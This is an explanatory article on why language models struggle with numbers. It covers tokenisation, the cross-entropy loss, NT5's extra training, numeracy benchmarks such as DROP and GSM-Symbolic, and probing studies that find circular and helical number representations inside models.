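# Why language models struggle with numbers, and how NT5 and other training methods try to fix it

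## What does a language model see when it reads a number?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow a given passage. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing, and today's chatbots run on such models. That writing includes prices, dates, scores and populations, but the model receives them in the same form as the words around them, as strings of symbols. *Representing Numbers in NLP* (2021), a survey of natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), observed that language systems rarely give numbers special consideration. Neuroscientists, by contrast, broadly agree that the human brain represents numbers differently from words.

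Treating numbers as ordinary text leads language models to make mistakes. They have miscounted, made errors in long sums and, in one well-known case, ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers have tried to measure such failures, explain them and train models to avoid them. In one of the simpler attempts, *NT5?!*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an existing model extra training with numbers without changing its design.

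### Numeracy and mathematics

*Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) defines numeracy as the ability to understand and work with numbers. For a language model, this means reading, comparing, counting and calculating with numbers in text. Take the sentence "The town grew from 9,870 to 12,345 people." A numerate reader can count two population figures and five digits in the later one. The reader can also tell that 12,345 is the larger figure, even though it starts with a smaller digit, and calculate that the town gained 2,475 people.

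Counting, judging size and arithmetic are separate skills, and a system may have one without another. The main distinction in Ni (2026), *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, is between representing a number's value and carrying out a procedure on its digits. A model could identify the larger of two numbers and still subtract them wrongly, or subtract them correctly by rote with no usable sense of how large the result is. *Representing Numbers in NLP* divides the field into seven subtasks, according to whether a task needs an exact or an approximate answer and whether its numbers are abstract or measure something in the world.

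Reading a number takes numeracy, which Ni distinguishes from mathematics. Mathematics involves abstract reasoning, logic and proof, while numeracy is closer to literacy. Skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee numeracy, since models that could handle Olympiad-level problems have still made mistakes in elementary comparisons.

Language models also need numeracy to reason about numbers in text. To answer "By how many people did the town grow?", a model must find the right two figures in the passage, work out from the question that it should subtract, and then subtract. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, call numeracy the first step in this kind of reasoning. Their example is that readers must know that "23" is larger than "twenty-two" before they can find the largest item in a list.

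### Numerals and words

A number is a quantity, and a numeral is the string of symbols that stands for it. The ordinary way of writing numerals relies on place value, meaning that each digit counts for ten times as much as the same digit one place to its right:

12,345 = 1 × 10,000 + 2 × 1,000 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 1

The digit 1 contributes ten thousand to 12,345, but it would contribute only one in the last position. This is why 12,345 is larger than 9,870, even though the 9 in the thousands place is a bigger digit. Someone reading from the left can't tell what the first digit is worth until they reach the end and know how many digits the number has.

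Knowing the letters of "town" gives no clue to what a town is, so a learner has to see the word in use, preferably often. But anyone who knows the ten digits and the place-value rule can work out the exact meaning of a numeral, even one that nobody has written before. There are also infinitely many numerals, and most of them are rare. In clinical records from a London hospital, Spithourakis and Riedel found that numerals made up only 4.3% of the running text but more than 40% of the distinct items in it.

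This distribution is about the worst possible for a system that learns each item from the words around it. The older models that Spithourakis and Riedel criticised kept a fixed list of known words and replaced every numeral outside the list with a single "unknown" symbol, which erased its value. Current models avoid that loss by cutting unfamiliar strings into smaller known pieces, but the text they train on is still unbalanced. According to Ni, round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate it, and long numerals are scarce.

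### From text to prediction

Before the model does anything with the sentence about the town, a fixed procedure called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers, some of them erratically (in an example of Ni's, 12345 stays whole while 12346 becomes 123 and 46). Suppose, to keep things simple, a tokeniser that gives every digit a token of its own. The sentence then becomes:

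The | town | grew | from | 9 | , | 8 | 7 | 0 | to | 1 | 2 | , | 3 | 4 | 5 | people | .

Every token has a position in the model's vocabulary, a list of fixed length that typically held about 30,000 entries around 2019. The tokeniser passes only this position to the model. If "7" is entry 489, the model receives 489, which is unrelated to the value seven.

The model uses that entry number to look up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In the standard version of T5, a model that Google researchers released in 2019, each embedding has 768 numbers. They start as random values, and training adjusts them. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regress, Don't Guess* that models learn the embeddings of number tokens like any others, and so have to recover the structure of numbers from data. Nothing in the design puts the vector for 7 between those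 for 6 and 8, so training will arrange them that way only if it helps the model predict its training text.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, which combine them mainly through attention. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced T5, describes attention as replacing each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the rest. The model computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so a token can draw more on the tokens that matter to it than on others. After attention, a small neural network transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process.

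A weighted average ignores order, so on its own it could not distinguish 12,345 from 54,321, which contain the same five digits. Models therefore add a signal about position. With that and enough layers, the vector at "people" can come to hold the information that the digits before it form a population figure, and that this figure is larger than the earlier one. Whether it does depends on what the model has learned in training.

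The last step is the prediction. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If ψ(s) is the score of token s, then

p(s) = e^ψ(s) / (sum of e^ψ(s′) over all tokens s′ in the vocabulary)

so that every probability is positive and they add up to 1. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and starts again. After "The town grew from 9,870 to" it might give "1" a probability of 0.3, "9" a probability of 0.1, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. The figure 12,345 never leaves the model as a quantity. It comes out as a "1", then a "2", then a comma, and so on, and the opening "1" settles very little, since it could equally begin 1,234, which would make nonsense of "grew".

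### What the training loss measures

Training consists of a great many small corrections. The model predicts the next token of a real text, a formula called the loss scores the prediction, and the training procedure shifts the model's internal values slightly to lower the score. For next-token prediction the usual formula is cross-entropy, and for a single token it is short:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

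A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Training lowers the average loss over all the tokens in the text. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this loss closely resembles the one used for classifying images. The comparison is apt because the tokens serve as categories, like "cat" and "lorry", with no distances between them.

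Suppose each whole number is one token and the correct continuation is 12,345. Two models both give it a probability of 0.2, but the first puts the remaining 0.8 on 12,346 and the second puts it on 92,345. Both models have a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, even though the first model's wrong answer is off by 1 and the second's is off by 80,000. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct token, so it doesn't reflect how far away the wrong answers are.

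Splitting the number into digits doesn't make the loss depend on numerical distance. During training, the model receives the correct earlier digits each time it predicts the next one. Suppose the first model gives the final 5 a probability of 0.2 and puts 0.8 on 6, while the second gives the opening 1 a probability of 0.2 and puts 0.8 on 9. Both are certain of every other token, which adds −ln 1 = 0 to the loss, so both losses are again −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The correction that follows doesn't depend on distance either. It lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it, regardless of the token's numerical value.

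In *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) consider this mismatch a fundamental reason why models remain unreliable when a task needs precise numbers. They write that cross-entropy penalizes confusing 3 with 4 as much as confusing 3 with 7. Like Zausinger and colleagues, they add a second loss that accounts for the distance between values.

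One task in the original T5 experiments was to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5. Raffel and colleagues rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and wrote it as text, so 2.57 became the string "2.6". They described this as turning a problem about a continuous quantity into a choice among 21 classes.

A model trained this way may still learn distances between numbers, because the data may contain information about distance even though the loss does not. Towns of similar size turn up in similar sentences. Over many examples, a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each number occurs in a given context. If real populations cluster, a good predictor's probabilities will therefore cluster too.

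In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) trained small models to write numerical answers token by token with plain cross-entropy, and compared them with standard methods that output a number directly. The token-writing models did about as well on ordinary prediction tasks. In another test, a model had to recover the shape of a bell curve from 1,024 samples using binary digits. With ten or more digits, there are at least as many possible answers as samples, so a simple histogram becomes very noisy. The token-writing model had a lower error than theory predicts for such histograms. Song and Bahri tentatively suggest that these models tend to produce smooth curves when data are scarce.

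That is decent evidence against the strong form of the complaint about cross-entropy. But each of those models was trained on a narrow numerical task, while a general language model learns from numbers scattered through prose. Song and Bahri warn that a model with no initial sense of numerical distance may need additional data to acquire one. Such data are scarce for rare numerals.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

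Training usually happens in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens in a huge body of unlabelled text, which itself supplies the correct tokens. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as questions paired with their answers. Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) explains that the combination often works far better than training on the labelled examples alone. Raffel and colleagues measured the difference on SQuAD, a test where the answer to each question is a phrase from a given passage. Their baseline model gave exactly the right answer 80.9% of the time with pretraining and 50.3% without it.

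Two pretrained models are especially important to research on numeracy. *BERT* (2018) introduced a model of the same name. Its pretraining selects 15% of the tokens in a text, masks most of them, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Adapting BERT to a task requires only one additional output layer, which typically labels a text or marks the answer in a passage, so the standard model does not write free-form answers.

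T5 treats every task, from translation to question answering, as turning input text into output text. Its encoder reads the input, and its decoder generates the output token by token. Pretraining removes 15% of the tokens from the input and trains the model to generate the missing stretches.

If the word "grew" is hidden in the sentence about the town, the context leaves only a few candidates, but if "12,345" is hidden, nearly any figure above 9,870 would fit. The model can learn what population figures look like from guessing the number, but it gets no practice in subtraction, because nothing in the sentence determines the answer. Ni notes that few texts on the web spell out a calculation step by step.

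Researchers can supply the missing practice in a stage between the other two. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) examined the general idea, continuing the pretraining of an existing model on text closer to its eventual use. The experiments covered biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews, with two classification tasks for each, and the adapted models were competitive with the best of the time. This is further pretraining. (Current usage also has "mid-training" and "post-training" for work on a model after its first stage.)

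For numeracy, a program can generate any quantity of extra training exercises. Yang and colleagues started with the smallest pretrained T5, which has 60 million adjustable values, and trained it further on generated questions about numbers and then on SQuAD. They then fine-tuned it on their target task, answering questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage.

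## How is a model's skill with numbers measured?

NT5's target task was DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), a benchmark from 2019. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Each DROP item has a passage from Wikipedia, a question about it and the answer. In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that a model could not answer just by finding the right phrase, which the best models could already do as well as people on the SQuAD benchmark.

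They began with passages that recount a series of events and contain many numbers. Reports of American football games and history articles suited them best, and they added other passages with at least twenty numbers, for a total of about 7,000. They then paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to write the questions. Each worker saw five passages and had to write at least twelve questions. BiDAF, a question-answering model that was already no longer among the best, tried to answer each question, and workers could submit only those it got wrong. This produced 96,567 questions.

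The answer to a DROP question is a number, a date, or one or more phrases copied from the passage or the question. In the development set, which researchers use to check models while building them, about 62% of the answers are numbers and about 32% are single phrases. Many questions require working with numbers or dates even when the answer is a phrase. For example, to answer whether King Charles travelled first to Castile or to Barcelona, a model has to compare 1517 with 1518. Dua and colleagues labelled 350 questions by hand and found that 28.8% needed subtraction, 16.5% counting and 11.7% addition.

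### Scoring a DROP answer

In one passage, a 1981 painting sold for $16.3 million, against a high estimate of $12 million. The question is how many dollars above the estimate it sold for, and the correct answer is 4300000. A model has to find both amounts, work out that it needs to subtract, do the subtraction, and write the millions out in full. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million", so it found the right sentence but did no arithmetic.

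DROP has two scores. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to the correct one, after the scorer has removed articles and tidied the formatting, and 0 if it isn't. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Dua and colleagues added a rule for numbers. If the number in the answer is wrong, F1 is 0, however many other words match. Here is how some answers to the painting question would score:

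| Model's answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4300000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4300000 dollars | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4299999 | 0 | 0 |
| $16.3 million | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, one of the model's two words is correct (P = 0.5) and nothing is missing (R = 1).

The rule stops a wrong number from earning partial credit for a matching word. If the correct answer were "4300000 dollars", ordinary F1 would give "4299999 dollars" half marks for the word "dollars". Under the rule, an answer that is one dollar out scores the same as one that is twelve million out. Neither this score nor ordinary F1 takes numerical distance into account, which was also the complaint about cross-entropy. That seems fair enough for questions with one exact answer, but it would be a poor way to test whether a model has a rough sense of size. A scorer that compares answers word by word would also reject "4.3 million", which is correct.

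### What the first DROP scores measured

BERT did best among the existing models, with an F1 of 32.7 out of 100. Dua and colleagues built their own model, NAQANet, which scored 47.0. To estimate human performance, they answered 560 of the test questions themselves and scored 96.4.

BERT's result is weak evidence about its numeracy. It got 64.6% of the single-phrase answers exactly right but only 14.5% of the number answers, largely because it could only mark phrases in the passage. Even if it could subtract perfectly, it could not have answered 4300000, because that number isn't in the passage about the painting.

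NAQANet could answer in more ways. It could select a phrase from the passage or the question, choose a count from 0 to 9, or build a sum by giving every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero. For the town that grew from 9,870 to 12,345, it had to give the first figure a minus and the second a plus. An ordinary program then worked out the result, so NAQANet's score depends on choosing the right numbers and signs, and very little on calculating.

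DROP tests whether a model can get the right figure from a passage, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reading or the calculation failed. For example, one passage mentions a battle in 1683 that marked the start of a 15-year war, and the question asks when the war ended. The answer is 1698, but NAQANet gave 1668. Since 1683 − 15 = 1668, it seems to have found the right two numbers and subtracted instead of adding. A model that chose addition but added incorrectly would also score zero on the question. GenBERT and NT5 both used DROP as their main test, so their scores have the same limitation.

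### EQUATE, NumerSense and NumGLUE

In EQUATE (2019), one of three other tests from this period, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The town has 12,345 people" implies that the town has more than 12,000. The task requires comparing numbers and sometimes doing arithmetic, but with only two or three possible labels, a model can be right by luck or by picking up on wording.

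NumerSense (2020) hides a number word in a statement of common knowledge, such as how many legs a bird has, and has the model fill it in. The task resembles BERT's pretraining, so researchers could test a model on it without extra training. It tests whether the model has learned a fact that involves a small number, so a model could do well on it without being able to add.

NumGLUE (2022) tests whether one system can handle eight tasks, including word problems, reading comprehension and fill-in-the-blank questions. The tasks differ so much that an average score is hard to interpret, so the separate scores are more informative.

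### Testing one skill at a time

If reading and calculation get mixed up, one remedy is to take away the reading. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, did this with short exercises based on the Chinese school curriculum. There are 17 tasks and four ways of writing numbers (integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation). Some pairings make no sense or are too complex, which leaves 41 combinations. A few examples:

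- Add two fractions: 3/8 + 2/5 = 31/40
- Find the larger decimal: 44.418 and 65.669 → 65.669
- Add digit by digit without carrying: 50404 and 97871 → 47275
- Convert to scientific notation: 50400 → 5.04e4

A program generated 1,000 questions for each task and length, with numbers of up to 20 digits for the harder tasks and up to 100 digits for the easier ones. A model can often find the larger of two integers by checking which has more digits, so a harder version prevents this shortcut by using pairs such as 12949 and 12961, which have the same length and begin with the same digits.

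Besides exact match, *Number Cookbook* reports how many digits are correct ("digit match") and how many digits too long or too short the answer is. Suppose the correct sum is 1287. An answer of 1277 has three of four digits right and the right length, while 287 also has three digits right but is one digit short. These scores help to identify what a model gets wrong. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to pick the larger of two integers, its digit match was about the same as its exact match, which suggests that it copied numbers correctly but sometimes chose the wrong one. Digit match doesn't measure how close an answer is to the correct value, since 1286 and 2287 both score 0.75.

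The instructions were to give the answer directly, without intermediate steps or a calculator. The results therefore measure what a model can do without writing out its working, which may be much less than it can do with it. The test also can't show whether a model would have picked the right numbers from a report, because the prose was removed.

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on numbers together with their surrounding material. Its benchmark, NumericBench, has six datasets, covering lists of numbers, share prices, weather records, number sequences, plain arithmetic, and strings of mixed letters and digits. One question asks how many numbers are in the string "effV2x98o7Lo" (three, because 98 counts once). Another asks on how many days in a given period a share closed higher than it opened. Arithmetic answers must be correct to two decimal places, and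 answers to the string questions must give the exact count. The other questions are multiple choice with eight options, so random guessing would score about 12.5%.

Most models did badly on the tables. On questions that asked for a total, an average or a similar summary of the share prices, no model scored above 19%. Poor numeracy probably isn't the only reason, because those items average about 27,600 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. To count the days when a price rose, a model must find the period, compare two prices for each day and keep a running total, and a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy generally fell as the context got longer. Their three student volunteers scored 100% on nearly everything but only 52.6% on the number sequences, so it would be unreasonable to expect full marks from a model there.

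Models that do well on bare exercises don't always do well with numbers in context. Ni tested three families of 2026 models on both benchmarks, and the ranking differed between the two. A model that does well on *Number Cookbook* may still be a poor choice for reading accounts.

*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that examines how models reach an answer. A person working out 98 × 14 may notice that 98 is close to 100 and calculate 1,400 − 28 = 1,372, but no such shortcut helps with 73 × 14. The benchmark's 4,800 program-generated multiple-choice items cover eight types of shortcut, with numbers of 2 to 16 digits. Each problem comes in three matched versions, with a good shortcut, a partial one or none.

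Under ordinary step-by-step instructions, the five models Zhuang and colleagues tested used shortcuts on fewer than 40% of the suitable four-digit problems. When asked whether a problem had a shortcut, the models nearly always said yes. When asked to write new problems with a valid shortcut, they succeeded 2% to 24% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out shortcuts without understanding when they work. The evidence is suggestive, but a model that leans towards "yes" would produce the same pattern on the judging task. The five models were also small or fairly old, the most capable being GPT-4.1-mini. Not using a shortcut also doesn't make an answer wrong, since a model can multiply 98 by 14 the long way and still get 1,372.

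### Changing the numbers in familiar problems

Many researchers test arithmetic with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems published in 2021. Leading models now get more than 95% of them right, according to Ni. But the problems have been public for years and may be in models' training text. A model could then score well partly by remembering answers, a problem known as contamination.

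In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates. Each template has blanks for the names and numbers, with conditions such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and checked ten versions of each by hand. A model that had learned the method should do as well on these as on the originals, but most of the 25 models did worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and argued more broadly that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

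Critics soon found that the new numbers are bigger, which is a simpler explanation for part of the drop. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examined the one template the original paper prints in full. The GSM8K question involves 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template requires more than 100 toys and at least 85 balls. Using separate addition tests, the post estimated that Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B the gap was only 0.8 points, so bigger numbers lower accuracy much more for some models than for others.

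Chance also plays a part, because there are only 100 original questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting any given question right. Its average score out of 100 is 90, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3

so anything from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable. A difference of three or four points between the old questions and the new ones may mean nothing.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined both objections using 20 of the original models. They used a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only 8 of the 20. They also confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger overall than in the originals. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. These results don't prove that the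 other models were unaffected, because 100 questions are too few to reveal a small drop, but they make the original claim about reasoning look much too broad.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Such details reduced accuracy by as much as 65%.

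Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate them with the help of a language model. The drop on the full set was similar to the original one. The post argues that many of the added details were ambiguous, and that a sensible reader might well act on them. A second language model judged the added detail truly irrelevant in 117 of the 945 questions, and on those the drop was at most two points. The objection is reasonable, but a language model that decides which details are ambiguous may throw out exactly the ones that confuse language models. The objection also doesn't fit the kiwi question very well, because a kiwi's size doesn't change the count.

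GSM-Ranges tests how the size of the numbers in a problem affects a model's performance. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that about 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000, as are about 98% in two other popular datasets, so high scores on these datasets are little evidence of skill with larger numbers. To build GSM-Ranges, they took 100 GSM8K problems and replaced the numbers at six levels, from new numbers with the same number of digits up to numbers between one million and ten million.

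Shrestha and colleagues also separated logical errors from errors in calculation or copying, which DROP doesn't distinguish. In one problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class who pay $15 each. Her weekly income is (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425. When a model gets this wrong, GPT-4o rewrites its working as a short program and a computer runs it. If the model had the right formula but wrote 7,325, the program returns 7,425, and the mistake counts as one of calculation or copying. If the model didn't multiply the 5 weekday classes by five days, the program computes (5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = 2,925, which is still wrong, and the mistake counts as logical. The researchers checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 197.

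Logical errors became more common as the numbers grew, by up to 14 percentage points among the nine models tested, although the method for solving each problem stayed the same. GPT-4o showed almost no increase. Shrestha and colleagues think training left the models unfamiliar with large numbers. Another possibility is that unrealistic problems confuse the models. At the top level, for example, Judy teaches more than three million classes a day.

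### Comparing models with different tokenisers

All of these tests measure the length of a number in digits, but a model works with tokens. In the addition tests from ICLR Blogposts, Llama-3-8B received each number of up to three digits as a single token, while Phi-3.5-mini received every digit separately. The two numbers in 147 + 562 are therefore two tokens for Llama-3-8B and six for Phi-3.5-mini. If one model does better, the reason may be its tokeniser, its size or its training data.

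Among the 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 compared long decimals more reliably than its rivals, while Google's Gemini 3 was better at counting digits. Ni attributes such differences to the tokenisers. That may be right, but the companies' models differ in many other ways, and comparing finished products can't rule those out as causes.

The wording of the instructions can also change results. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts on the eight models whose scores had differed significantly on GSM-Symbolic. For five of those models, the difference was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. Llama-3-8B often returned nothing when the worked examples followed an unfamiliar layout, and a scorer counts an empty answer as wrong even if the model could have solved the problem.

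To measure a tokeniser's effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokeniser. This is expensive, so they usually use small models, as *Number Cookbook* did.

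## How much do models learn about numbers from ordinary text?

Language models learn a good deal about numbers from ordinary text. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small models that researchers train to read some property from another model's internal vectors. If a probe can recover the value 47 from the vector for "47", and can do the same for numbers it wasn't trained on, then the vectors contain information about value. Other experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses that information.

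### Early probes of word vectors

Wallace and colleagues used probes because NAQANet, the model built for DROP, was surprisingly good at comparing numbers, even though nothing in its design represents size or compares two values. Its F1 was 49.2 on the whole development set but 89.0 on either-or comparisons such as "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?"

This skill had a limited range. On superlative questions, such as how long the longest field goal was, NAQANet's F1 was 67.7. Wallace and colleagues then changed every number in a passage by the same random amount, by adding or multiplying, which kept the numbers in the same order. Adding between 1 and 20 lowered F1 by 3.6 points, while multiplying by 11 or more lowered it by 35.7. Training on extra copies of the passages with altered numbers roughly doubled the score on superlative questions with large numbers, so the model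 could learn to handle large numbers from examples.

To find out where the skill came from, Wallace and colleagues gave probes three tasks:

- List maximum: find the largest of five numbers of similar size.
- Decoding: output the value of a number.
- Addition: output the sum of two numbers.

The probes received only the numbers' vectors. They trained on 80% of the whole numbers in a range and were then tested on the other 20%. These are some of the results for list maximum, where guessing would score 20%:

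| Source of the vectors | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| GloVe | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 52% |
| Untrained character network | 97% | 87% | 84% |

GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it. In the decoding task, its typical error was about 14 for numbers up to 999, but 174 for numbers up to 9,999. BERT's errors were more than twice as large in both ranges.

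The character network in the last row of the table reads a numeral's symbols, but its internal values are random, so it has learned nothing from text. It still beat GloVe and BERT, which means that a probe can do well from spelling alone. Spelling can't explain GloVe's results, though, because GloVe treats "47" as an indivisible word. Its vectors must have picked up information about size from the surrounding words.

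Even so, the probes did poorly on numbers outside the range they had trained on. After training on numbers from 0 to 150, the list-maximum probe was tested on numbers from 151 to 160. It scored 19% with GloVe vectors, which is no better than guessing, and 35% with BERT's vectors.

### Numbers as points on circles

Later work found that language models tend to arrange numbers in repeating patterns. If one component of the vectors for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on rises and falls once every ten numbers, it has a period of 10. A Fourier transform splits a sequence into waves of different periods. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied it to the number embeddings of many pretrained models and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods make sense in decimal notation, because the last digit repeats every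 ten numbers and every second number is even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole pattern. A number a has a position on a circle of period T:

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

Going from a to a + 1 moves the point 360/T degrees around the circle. The formula uses four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds the number a itself as a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. This gives nine values for each number, and a matrix C, fitted to the model, turns them into a vector of the model's usual length:

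vector for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

With numbers in this form, a model can add them by adding angles. Here is how it works for 47 + 36:

| Period | Angle for 47 | Angle for 36 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | dividing it by 5 leaves 3 |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 468° = 108° | its last digit is 3 |
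| 100 | 169.2° | 129.6° | 298.8° | its last two digits are 83 |

The vectors hold sines and cosines instead of angles, but school trigonometry covers the difference. For two angles α and β,

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar rule gives the sine.

The circle of period 100 is enough to identify 83 only if the angle is accurate, so the other circles help. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, and an error of 10° would leave every answer from 81 to 85 possible. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, so the same error still leaves 3 as the nearest last digit, and 83 is the only one of those five answers that ends in 3.

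Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. Waves with long periods raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer, and waves with short periods picked out the right one among them. When the model added 15 and 93 to get 108, one layer raised the scores of even numbers and a later layer raised the scores of numbers ending in 8.

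To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced vectors inside GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable values. In a sum such as 12 + 36, they swapped the vector for 12 with one that their formula produced for 47. If the model adds with the helix, the score of the token "83" should go up. Over 100 pairs of sums, the score of the new answer rose by 7.21 on average at the most responsive layer. Inserting GPT-J's own vector for the number raised it by 8.34, and a formula that used powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses to add.

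The helix works less well for other operations. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the model's own vector raised it by 7.86, so the vectors must contain something else that helps with multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. To multiply with waves, a model would have to convert them back into digits, multiply, carry, and convert the result into waves again.

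Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below 100, each a single token, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked at numbers up to 2,000 and found a separate circle with ten positions for each digit. For example, 375 has one point for the 3, one for the 7 and one for the 5, each on its own circle. The last digit's circle is the same as the helix's circle of period 10.

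Their probes got every digit of an unseen number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that read the whole value from one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3's doesn't, so the digit circles don't depend on one tokeniser. The circles would also fit the wrong answers that models give to sums, which are often off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

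Levy and Geva also moved a digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model produced exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, and came close about half the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number in some other way.

Similar patterns have turned up in many models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports them in every layer of six models from three families. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe designed around such waves that recovered numbers from the embeddings of several models almost perfectly. One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. In the others, some arithmetic errors involved numbers whose embeddings strayed from it, and moving those embeddings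 back into line improved accuracy. (Some newer training losses and number encodings impose periodic patterns from the start.)

### Where the patterns come from

Pretraining on text seems to matter for these patterns. When Zhou and colleagues trained the GPT-2-XL network on addition from scratch, the short-period waves did not appear and accuracy was lower. When the untrained network started with embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums.

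Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked what in the text produces the patterns in *Convergent Evolution*, a follow-up by much of the same team. Part of the answer is how common each number is. They counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web pages, and the counts alone had waves of period 2, 5 and 10, presumably because round numbers are so common. A model could therefore develop the same waves just by recording these frequencies.

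So Fu and colleagues also tested whether a probe could use the patterns. They trained several models of about 300 million adjustable values on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, and then trained simple probes to read a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They corrected the scores for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

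A κ of 0% means chance performance, and 100% means a perfect score. One of the models was a Transformer, the attention-based design used by T5 and most current language models. Its κ was 96% for telling odd from even and 85% for the last digit, which means it got about 87% of last digits right. Another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and has no attention. Its wave of period 10 was stronger than the Transformer's, but its probe scores were no better than chance.

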